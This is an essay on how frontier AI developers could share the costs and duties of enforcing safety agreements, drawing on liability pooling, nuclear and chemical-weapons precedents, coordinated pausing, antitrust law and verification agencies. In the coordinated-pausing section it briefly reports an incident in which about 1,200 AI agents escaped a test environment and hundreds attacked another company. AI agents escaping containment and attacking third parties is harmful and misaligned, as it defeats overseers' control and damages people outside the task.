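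Exemptions also create sudden jumps in what developers owe. If an AI agreement excused every developer with revenue of $5bn or less, D would pay nothing, but with one more dollar of revenue it would owe $20m. This would strongly encourage D to stay small without encouraging it to become safer.

Knight doesn't want to charge every polluter the same rate either. People in very cold countries need more heating, and it seems unfair to treat their emissions like those of someone who enjoys powerful cars. A similar contrast in AI might be between a developer that handles dangerous capabilities to build defences against them and one that skips safety tests to release a product sooner. Knight's alternative weighs overall welfare, the welfare of the worst off, and how responsibly each party has acted. Under this approach, D would probably get a discount for its size but still contribute something.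 The approach is fairer than a cutoff but harder to write into an agreement, because it doesn't determine how large the discount should be.

### Charging those who benefit

A related view assigns the burden to those who gain from the dangerous activity, whether or not they carry it out. Under this view, which Caney calls the beneficiary-pays principle, someone who gains from a policy pursued by others owes something towards the harm it does to third parties. Caney points out that this abandons the polluter-pays principle rather than revising it, because a beneficiary may have caused none of the harm.

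The contribution and benefit principles differ most over suppliers. A chipmaker that sells to all four developers might earn billions from their race without training any models. It would owe nothing under the contribution principle but a large sum under the benefit principle. The benefit principle would also exclude most of Google's advertising income, which doesn't come from building dangerous AI, while the ability principle would count it.

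Caney's main objection to the benefit principle concerns people born long after the activity began. Without industrialization, different people would have been born, so nobody alive today can be said to be better off because of it. This objection hardly applies to AI companies, which existed before they earned most of their profits. A more practical problem is that so many groups benefit from AI, including hospitals, programmers and students, that charging all of them would resemble a general tax. The principle works better as a reason to include chipmakers and cloud companies in funding enforcement than as a complete rule for dividing the funding.

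### When one developer can't pay

So far the bill has been for running the agreement. A catastrophe could create a far larger one. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a way to divide it:

1. A court finds a frontier AI firm liable for a catastrophe.
2. The firm pays as much as it can.
3. The other frontier firms cover the rest, each in proportion to its riskiness.

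Suppose D causes $10bn of harm and can pay only $2bn. A, B and C split the remaining $8bn in proportion to their risk scores of 40, 30 and 10, so A owes $4bn, B $3bn and C $1bn. These are heavy charges, at about 7% of A's annual revenue, 12% of B's and 10% of C's.

The proposal addresses what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can pay only $2bn loses the same amount in a $2bn disaster as in a $10bn one, so the law gives it no financial reason to prevent the extra $8bn of harm. Victims bear that $8bn, and Friedman's rule shifts it to other firms that can reduce the danger.

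Friedman takes the structure from the guaranty associations that American states set up for insurance. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state help pay its customers' claims. The scoring follows the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which protects bank deposits in the United States and charges banks under formulas that combine financial and risk measures. For AI firms, Friedman suggests a formula that includes a firm's computing power, its revenue from AI products and the number of parameters in its models (the values adjusted during training).

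A firm has a reason to watch its rivals if it might have to pay for their disasters. If D has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10bn disaster, the expected annual cost is $40m to A, $30m to B and $10m to C. An inspection programme that halved the chance would save them $20m, $15m and $5m a year. If the programme cost $10m, either A or B would gain by paying for it alone, though each might wait for the other to pay. If it cost $25m, no firm would pay for it alone, even though it would save the three firms $40m between them.

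Shared liability therefore reduces second-order free-riding but doesn't end it. Friedman expects firms to respond with joint agreements on safety practices, outside audits, and mutual insurance funds like those that many large American law firms have formed. A fund could offer better cover to members with better safeguards, and it could collect the $25m for inspections in advance. It would still need access to D's laboratories, because the risk of a $4bn bill gives A a reason to inspect them but no right to enter.

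The scheme also needs courts that will hold the first firm liable. Friedman acknowledges that if they rarely do, other firms will have little to fear from the shared liability.

### The chemical weapons rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already charges states for the checks their own weapons make necessary. Article IV requires a state that holds chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, unless the treaty's Executive Council decides otherwise, for international inspectors to verify their storage and destruction. Article V applies the same rule to the factories that produced the weapons. Under Article VIII, members share the treaty organisation's other costs using the UN scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income.

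The convention therefore combines the contribution principle with the ability principle, and an AI agreement could do the same. If inspections of the four developers cost $70m of the $100m, the group could split that $70m by risk and the other $30m by revenue. A would then pay $46m, B $28.5m, C $10m and D $15.5m.

A state can pay for an inspection without controlling it, because the inspectors work for the international organisation. Under the White House accord, however, each company both chooses and pays its outside auditor.

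The convention has also run into the problem Caney raised about polluters who don't pay. When Syria joined in 2013, during a civil war, it said it couldn't afford to destroy its weapons. Other governments paid for much of the work, since leaving the weapons in place would have been worse than departing from the rule.

The rule is easier to apply to chemical weapons than to AI. Inspectors can count shells and weigh chemicals, and a state's bill shrinks as it destroys them. Nobody can measure a model's risk that way, and AI developers intend to keep building. Charging by declared risk also rewards a party for declaring less, so an AI agreement would have to punish concealment heavily or rely on figures that someone else can check, such as a cloud provider's records of computing power.

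### The nuclear industry's pool

American nuclear law is closer to Friedman's proposal. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and added a pool in 1975 that makes reactor operators pay for one another's accidents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* (1960), as amended to July 2026, gives the current amounts. An operator of a large reactor must carry $500m of cover for its site. If an accident costs more, all operators of large reactors share the excess, whoever caused it. Each can owe up to $158.026m per reactor for one accident, plus a surcharge, but no more than $24.714m in any year. An operator that owed the maximum would take more than six years to pay it.

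The reactor operators' insurance pool shows that a government can make competitors insure one another, but it gives much less support to charging them by risk. The U.S. Code limits each operator to a pro rata share of the claims and sets the same maximum for every large reactor, so an operator with an excellent safety record can owe as much per reactor as one with a poor record.

According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, the 1975 law let the regulator set lower premiums based on a reactor's size, location and other factors related to its hazard. Congress removed that clause in 1988, when it raised the maximum premium from $5m to $63m per reactor. In 2024 it extended the scheme to 2065 without restoring the clause.

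Counting reactors can produce odd results. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the example of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors. The law treats such a group as one reactor, so the plant's operator would owe up to $165.9m after a severe accident elsewhere, including the surcharge, compared with $995.6m for six large reactors. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the pool. An AI pool that counted models or training runs would face similar disputes over counting, and developers might divide their work to stay below a cutoff.

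An equal split would also be hard on small developers. If A, B and C split D's $8bn equally, each would owe about $2.67bn, which is 4% of A's revenue but 27% of C's.

The act protects victims, but it also protects operators by limiting their total liability to the insurance available. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports that critics call this an unjustified subsidy that distorts energy markets, while supporters say it guarantees victims money that ordinary lawsuits might deliver more slowly or not at all. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) adds that a cap on liability does nothing to limit the harm. No accident has yet exhausted an operator's own insurance and drawn on the pool, so we can't tell from its record how well competitors would pay for a catastrophe.

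### Size is a poor measure of danger

Friedman's formula may fail to measure the danger each developer creates, which the contribution principle is supposed to charge for. Suppose A, B, C and D use 55%, 28%, 12% and 5% of the group's computing power, and a formula gives equal weight to computing power and revenue. Their scores would be 57.5, 26.5, 11 and 5. D creates 20% of the danger but would pay 5% of the bill, the same as under the revenue rule. A contribution principle that relies on these measures is in practice the ability principle.

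Such a formula also gives the wrong incentive. If A doubled its spending on safeguards but kept the same revenue and computing power, its score would stay the same. A could lower its score only by becoming smaller.

In criticizing conventional regulation, Friedman warns that a rule covering only models above a fixed number of parameters might soon miss smaller models that new designs have made dangerous. A risk formula based on the number of parameters would miss them too.

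Computing power is still relevant, because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. It helps estimate how bad a disaster could be, but is much less useful for estimating how likely a particular developer is to cause one. That likelihood depends on the developer's testing, its security and who it gives access to.

The FDIC handles a similar problem by multiplying a measure of a bank's size by a rate that depends on its condition, including examiners' ratings. An AI version could multiply computing power and revenue by a rate that reflected auditors' findings and past incidents. D's rate would have to be nearly six times A's for the four developers to get their true scores. D would certainly contest that, so the pool would need examiners whose judgment could withstand a challenge. Friedman's formula looks simpler because it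 leaves out this assessment of risk.

A cruder formula based on a developer's accounts might still be worth using at the start, since the developer can't easily dispute its own figures. But it would be more honest to call the result a charge on size, and to add a charge for risk only when someone can measure that risk.

### Paying for a rival's carelessness

In the D example, C pays $1bn for a disaster that it did nothing to cause. This is hard to reconcile with the contribution principle. Caney argues that it would be unfair to make today's polluters pay for emissions by earlier generations, because people should pay only for harm they have created themselves. C could make the same complaint about D.

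The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, follows the principle more closely. It would make frontier developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, for instance when a model causes at least 100 deaths or more than $1bn of property damage within a year. Only developers that helped create the model, or released the files that made its use possible, could be liable under the bill. Victims could collect the full sum from any of these developers, which could then recover shares from the others according to how much each contributed to the harm.

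If D built its model alone, C would owe nothing under this bill, but the victims would receive $2bn and go uncompensated for the other $8bn. If D had instead adapted a model that A released for anyone to download, the victims could also collect from A. The bill is fairer than shared liability to developers that had no part in the disaster, but it leaves victims worse off when the responsible developer is small.

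This gives the best reply to C's complaint. Somebody has to bear the $8bn, and the victims have an even stronger claim that they did nothing to cause the disaster. C belongs to a group whose members all impose some risk on the public for profit. Whether a given risk ends in disaster is partly luck, and C's payment reflects the chance of harm that C created. This reply is convincing if D was unlucky, but much less so if D ignored warnings that C would have heeded.

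Sharing the loss might also make D more reckless, since others will pay for part of its failure. Friedman's main answer is that the others would pay only after D had lost all its own money. One drawback, Friedman says, is that a bankrupt developer's staff and technology could pass to someone less careful. The rule could therefore start the others' payments earlier and treat them as loans that D must repay. Friedman also notes that D can already leave the public with any damage it can't pay for. Under shared liability, that damage would fall on rivals with the expertise to notice D's carelessness and a reason to object to it.

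A sudden charge of 12% of revenue from the pool might still ruin B, leaving A and C with more to pay next time. The nuclear scheme reduces that danger by limiting annual payments. If the AI pool collected no more than 1% of revenue a year, B would pay its $3bn over 12 years, but the victims would wait just as long unless someone advanced them the money.

### Paying before the catastrophe

Some disasters would cost more than any pool could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, 160 times the combined annual revenue of the four developers. In the worst cases, no court would be left to award damages. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability is inadequate for governing frontier AI and in some respects makes matters worse. Ramakrishnan wants government institutions or neutral experts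 with the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

The threat of liability can make firms more careful before a disaster happens, but this depends on their judging the danger correctly. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, since caution would have slowed them down. The threat of liability would then have the least influence on the firms that need it most. Trout would require developers to buy insurance, which turns an uncertain future loss into a certain payment today.

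A companion paper, Trout (2024), applies the same idea to risks that private insurers can't cover. Developers would pay a government fee for each training run above a certain size. Independent experts would compete to forecast the risk, and the fee would reflect their estimates. A developer would face the cost while it could still change its plans. However, Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, so the proposal has the same problem of measuring danger by size.

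Developers can also arrange in advance for money to cover damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, under which investors put up money that pays for damage if a defined disaster occurs. Until then, the developer pays them a regular return, much like an insurance premium. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, consider such bonds alongside government support and a mutual insurer for frontier developers, because they think ordinary insurance can't cover society-wide risks from AI.

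The most useful early payment for enforcement is the $100m that funds inspectors, auditors and dispute panels. Charging developers for it according to the risk they create applies the contribution principle while there is still harm to prevent. It also requires much less money than shared liability does, since C's $10m a year is a hundredth of what it would owe after D's disaster.

However, no payment makes a dangerous training run acceptable, and a rich developer might treat a fee as permission to take risks. A, for example, could easily afford to double its $40m. The agreement would therefore need some limits that no developer could pay to exceed, and someone other than the paying developer would have to enforce them.

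## The case for equal duties to monitor and sanction one another

The other developers could enforce those limits. Every developer, whatever its size or capability, would have the same duty to watch the rest and to respond when one of them breaks a rule. This arrangement is attractive because no developer rules the others. B, C and D would have to rely on A's good faith if A did most of the judging and punishing, but when all four share the work, the other three can also act against A.

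Taken literally, the position splits the $100m bill into four equal parts.

| Developer | Equal share | Share as a percentage of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A | $25m | 0.04% |
| B | $25m | 0.10% |
| C | $25m | 0.25% |
| D | $25m | 0.50% |

D would pay at twelve times A's rate. Preventing rule by the strongest doesn't require this, because A could pay more without controlling the inspectors, as some states do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members of the UN General Assembly have one vote each, although rich countries pay far more of the budget. The four developers could divide the cost by revenue or risk and still have identical duties to report suspicions, vote on whether a breach has occurred and act on the result. They would need to collect the money in advance, since a member that supplies 60% of a budget can threaten to withhold its share.

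### Answering a breach by no longer complying

Equals can enforce an agreement through reciprocity, meaning that if one party breaks the rules, the others stop keeping them too. In the earlier example with invented payoffs, restraint takes 3 units from the developer that exercises it and gives each of the four developers 1 unit of safety. If they face that choice every year, a developer gets 1 unit a year while all four comply. One that cheats gets 3 units in the first year and 0 afterwards, once the others stop restraining themselves too. Cheating is therefore the better choice only if the developer expects the agreement to last less than three years. If the others take two years to notice, the cheat gets 6 units, and complying is better only if the developer expects the agreement to last more than six years.

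The threat is credible because the others lose nothing by carrying it out. Once D has cheated, A, B and C each give up 3 units to gain 3 units of safety, so they end with 0 whether they all carry on or all stop. People outside the agreement do much worse if the three stop, because they lose the protection that three careful developers were still providing.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies this kind of enforcement between two rival states or blocs. It examines a proposed processor, attached to an AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed and, in some versions, block forbidden computations. If the parties use the processor only for proof, it doesn't physically prevent cheating. Each state complies because it expects the other to retaliate, probably by abandoning the rules as well.

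Their model gives the agreement a value of 1 to each side, and gives both a catastrophe and losing the AI race a value of 0. A state has no reason to cheat when

*value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.*

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if cheating gives it more than a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance closer to 50%, because the other side can start racing almost at once. But if winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough. The threshold would return to roughly 75% if the risk of catastrophe rose to about a third.

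The model treats the two sides as equals, but AI developers are unequal, and reciprocity works worst against the party with the largest lead. Suppose that winning is again worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, but the leader would win 80% of the time if it cheated first and the laggard only 60%. Cheating is then worth 1.08 to the leader and 0.81 to the laggard, so the leader would break an agreement that the laggard would keep.

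Enforcement can also destroy the agreement it protects. Aarne and Petrie warn of a sudden collapse in which states turn large amounts of unrestricted computing power to methods they had previously banned. A false alarm could trigger this. Because the rules hold developers back, each developer also has a motive to treat a doubtful case as a breach and stop following them.

Trade law has a milder form of reciprocity. A country that wins a case at the World Trade Organization may withdraw trade concessions roughly equal to its loss. AI developers could withdraw benefits other than safety, such as shared warnings or access to joint research. That would make more sense than responding to D's untested release with three of their own.

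Even with equal duties, some developers' threats to leave would matter more than others'. The other developers would fear A's exit much more than C's, since A creates 40% of the risk and C only 10%. They would also fear D's exit more than C's, so D would gain influence by being dangerous.

### Power over one another's chips

The parties could instead hold the power to halt one another's computing, as in Finke's proposal for jointly held keys. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that run only with a current digital licence. The parties wouldn't expect to revoke licences often. The power to do so would mainly give countries falling behind a way to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

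How equal duties work in practice depends on how many signatures a licence needs. If all four developers must sign, any one of them can shut down the rest, and D could answer an accusation by halting A. If one signature is enough, D can keep its own chips running by signing for itself. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets some members combine against another. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to seek a veto over new rules to protect themselves from this. However, a veto lets the party most willing to accept risk limit how strict the rules can be.

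Halting a rival's chips is safer than abandoning one's own safeguards, since it leads to less AI development rather than more. But few governments would believe a threat to switch off the chips that hospitals and banks rely on. Aarne and Petrie suggest a veto that covers only chips for AI research and development, while chips already serving users keep running under basic rules. Any such plan assumes the parties can find the chips and stop their owners from tampering with them.

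### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a version in 2023 that developers could run without special chips. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarizes their scheme, which is called coordinated pausing:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause work on similar models.
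4. The developers investigate the dangerous capability and reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

Suppose developer B finds that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. If B stopped alone, developer A might release a similar model a month later, and B would lose customers without making anyone safer. If A has to stop too, B loses less by testing honestly.

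The scheme leaves room for disputes, because A has a strong incentive to claim that its model isn't similar to B's. A developer that has fallen behind might welcome a failed test, since it holds back the leaders. If A ignores the pause, the others' most obvious response is to resume work themselves, so the scheme still depends partly on reciprocity.

Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of a pausing scheme. Each developer could face public pressure to pause but decide for itself, or all of them could sign a formal agreement. Each developer could also sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses.

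Felstead calls this the most developed proposal for a pause, but so far it has influenced debate more than practice. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory stopped, because none could be sure the others would follow. In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and said a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who judges disputes.

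OpenAI paused some of its training after an accident in July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. But OpenAI made the decision to pause for itself, and that decision placed no duty on any rival to stop.

### How nuclear operators inspected one another

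Mutual inspection becomes unwieldy as a group grows. If each of four developers inspects the other three, they carry out 12 sets of inspections, and ten developers would carry out 90. American nuclear operators avoided this by setting up a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) explains that the operators submitted to inspection because they shared a reputation. The accident turned the public against the whole industry and brought stricter regulation, so every operator had a reason to worry about the others' plants. Trout points out that the operators already belonged to a compulsory insurance pool, but it hadn't led them to create an effective body to police themselves, which they did only after the accident.

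INPO inspects plants, collects good practice, and gives operators report cards and recommendations. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer and the federal regulator can add to that pressure. The insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, and the regulator can revoke an operator's licence. In one case, INPO brought about the dismissal of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the regulator.

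Trout considers the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But peer pressure can also suppress bad news. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to emerge, and other operators pressed them to settle.

AI developers share a reputation too, since a disaster caused by one could turn the public against all of them. Trout adds that they need to check one another even if they all mean well, because of the unilateralist's curse. As the number of developers acting alone grows, so does the chance that one of them mistakenly releases something dangerous. If each of four developers has an independent 5% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 19%.

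The closest body to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum supports independent safety research and has a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, but it has published little about how the arrangement works. Trout thinks mutual policing might grow out of the forum, but that it is still very far from resembling INPO. Its members would have to trust one another, make credible commitments, overcome their disagreements about the danger and comply with antitrust law.

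Trout, who works for an AI insurer, would design compulsory insurance to encourage developers to form a mutual company. The members would elect its board, and the company would police their safety. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*.

Mutual inspection would be harder for AI developers than it was for nuclear operators. Most of the operators in 1979 were utilities with regional monopolies, so they could open their plants to one another without losing customers. AI developers would be showing valuable secrets to direct competitors. American developers also don't need an operating licence, so a regulator has none to revoke when peer pressure fails.

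### When one party doesn't do its share

Suppose the four developers agree to pay $25m each and D refuses. If A, B and C split D's share equally, each pays about $33.3m. The philosopher Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that doing good is a shared project in which nobody owes more than they would if everyone did their part. On this view, A, B and C would each still owe $25m, and the inspectors would have $75m instead of $100m.

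Murphy's view explains why many people feel that someone else's laziness shouldn't add to their own work. But the view seems much less attractive in an emergency. If two adults see two children drowning and one adult walks away, it would be callous for the other to save only one child. Murphy's argument also concerns the duty to help others, whereas AI developers helped create the danger.

Caney treats non-compliance as a choice about who should bear the shortfall. If everyone complied, the people at risk would get the protection they are owed, and those responsible for that protection would share the burden fairly. When someone defaults, either the people at risk get less protection or the burden is shared unfairly. If D withheld its $25m, Caney's six responses to non-compliance would look something like this.

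| Response | What A, B and C could do |
|---|---|
| Accept a weaker target | Run a $75m programme and miss more breaches |
| Take on the defaulter's share | Pay about $33.3m each |
| Allow burdens on third parties | Charge small companies that use AI for the missing $25m |
| Let victims burden the defaulter | Excuse disruptive protests by people whom D's models endanger |
| Compromise other ideals | Save money through inspections that intrude more on users' privacy |
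| Change the incentives | Bar D from joint research until it pays |

Changing the incentives is the best long-term response, because D otherwise saves $25m by refusing to pay. But the inspectors need the money now, so the others should cover the gap, treat it as D's debt, and make further refusal expensive.

Caney's view that duties vary with an agent's situation counts against equal duties here, since it suggests that A should cover more of the gap than C. But everyone might share equally a modest duty, which Caney takes from the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, to signal their willingness to cooperate. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause sends such a signal, and D could make the same offer.

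### Why antitrust law is an obstacle

US competition law may forbid developers from policing one another, even if they are willing to do so. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few types, such as agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without considering any justification. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products.

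Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on the form of the pause. It is low if each developer decides on its own to pause, because the law requires proof of an agreement. A formal pact carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more effective, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

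A court might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead says a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

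Joint sanctions are legally risky too. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled against a group of clothing manufacturers that had boycotted shops selling copied designs. The group had its own system for finding and punishing offenders, similar to what A, B and C would need to cut off D.

Some lawyers think the danger is less serious. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects them under a doctrine allowing restraints that serve a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their case by calling for a slowdown when they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

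Such agreements are legally suspect for good reason. Clubic also describes how the European Commission fined carmakers about $1bn after they worked together on technology to cut emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that enforce a common safety standard might likewise agree not to exceed it.

These restrictions apply to companies, not to governments that make a treaty, so equal duties to sanction are legally easier to arrange between states.

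### Changing the law

Felstead (2026) proposes several remedies in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects qualifying joint research from per se condemnation and triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, if they were transparent, limited in time and open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats.

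Other remedies don't need Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the matter. A group of developers could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before acting on it.

Antitrust guidance would probably help with monitoring more than with pauses or sanctions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the antitrust agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity covers technical information about threats. It doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

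On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that the government would have to grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

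Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’*, the subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own, but object to competitors agreeing to do so. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, including Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that his company wouldn't wait for one. If a developer publicly signals that it is willing to cooperate, which seems like the least it could do, that signal can therefore become evidence against it.

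Officials reacted coolly to the idea of an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while asking for regulation, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing the rules behind a waiver. This is a serious problem for the case for equal duties, because members of a group can be equals among themselves and still rule over everyone outside it.

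The companies also disagreed about whether they needed an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google required no waiver. But in October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* relayed a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. The wider question of whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection remained open in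 mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put it to contributors.

The senators' exemption would protect developers that warn one another, but not those that pause together or jointly cut off an offender. For pauses, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Competitors could still report their suspicions, but a public authority would probably have to decide whether a developer had broken the law and what the penalty should be.

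## The case for an enforcer that develops no AI

A developer's competitors gain customers when it is found guilty, and an ordinary court would not let a judge with such a stake hear the case. A public authority gains no customers from the verdict. Suppose a verdict against D takes its main product off the market, and $1bn of its sales move to the other three developers in proportion to their revenue. A would gain about $632m, B $263m and C $105m.

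Developers can also be biased towards acquittal. If B skipped the same safety test as D, B will want D cleared, because the ruling would apply to B next. Outsiders can't see which motive decided a vote, so they have little reason to trust even an honest vote. The fourth position is therefore that a public authority or an independent body, rather than the developers, should judge violations and impose sanctions. The developers would still have to give that body access to their systems, information about accidents, and funding.

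An enforcer's independence depends more on who chooses it, pays it and can dismiss it than on whether it builds AI. A government that builds none may still want its own country's companies to win, and a private auditor may want its contract renewed.

### A verifier that responds in steps

The most ambitious design is an international agency that checks compliance and gradually increases pressure when something looks wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what such an agency could check when a developer uses thousands of AI chips for months at a time. The agency would confirm that the declared computing was what the developer claimed, and it would look for undeclared computing.

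Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people with little preparation, but a determined cheat could probably get round the hardware until researchers have made it much better.

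Any of these checks will sometimes accuse an honest developer. Suppose that 5% of developers break the rules in a given year, and that a check flags 90% of the violators and 10% of the honest developers. Among 1,000 developers, it would flag 45 of the 50 violators and 95 of the 950 honest developers, so only 32% of the flags would be correct. If a second, independent check of the same quality also flagged a developer, the chance of guilt would rise to 81%. A third such flag would raise it to about 97%.

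This is the main reason for a graded response, which might have four steps:

1. **Clarification.** The agency asks the developer to explain an anomaly, such as power use that doesn't fit its declared training runs.
2. **Investigation.** Inspectors look into the matter using a different method from the one that raised the alarm.
3. **Temporary halt.** The developer stops the disputed training run or release while a panel considers the evidence.
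4. **Penalties.** The panel finds a breach and imposes a cost.

The halt has to come before anyone has proved guilt, because nobody can take back a model once its files are on the internet. At 81% certainty, about one halt in five would stop an honest developer. The halt should therefore expire after a few weeks unless the panel renews it, and the common fund might compensate a developer that turns out to be innocent.

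A guilty developer might refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that an agency could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the rules could make refusal itself a breach. The second option seems better because the panel wouldn't have to guess what the developer was hiding. Baker and colleagues also recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action when the equipment that checks chips can also shut them down. As with shared chip licences, requiring several approvals makes abuse harder but deadlock more likely.

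### The conditional AI safety treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that relies on the AI safety institutes several governments have set up to test advanced models and study their risks. The institutes would set a threshold of training computation, and developers above it would have to open their models to repeated audits during development. Auditors would see the models' inner workings as well as their answers. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would make sure that development paused.

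The treaty is conditional because development continues unless the institutes object. Accredited private firms would audit each developer's security and management, cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used, and states would track the chips.

Much would depend on whether developers have to prove that a model is safe or the institutes have to prove that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues say the institutes should be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. They also cite Luca Righetti's point that success in a test of dangerous capability doesn't show that a model is dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. If the institutes had to prove danger, developers would win most doubtful cases. But putting the burden on developers might keep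 a safe model waiting a long time for approval, because tests can't yet certify that any model is safe.

The institutes would also have wide discretion over whom to regulate. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. As training methods improved, the institutes would have to keep revising their threshold.

Some of those proposals would let a joint international laboratory develop models that no one else may develop. Scholefield and colleagues propose no such exemption. Their choice fits the case for an independent enforcer, because an agency with its own frontier laboratory would have a stake in how strictly the rules applied to its competitors.

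The treaty is weaker on the independence of the institutes themselves, which belong to governments. Secrecy rules may limit each institute to closely examining models developed in its own country, leaving other countries to accept its results. The American institute would then judge American companies. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but leave final responsibility for enforcement with the states, so the American government would have to order the pause if the institutes objected to an American model.

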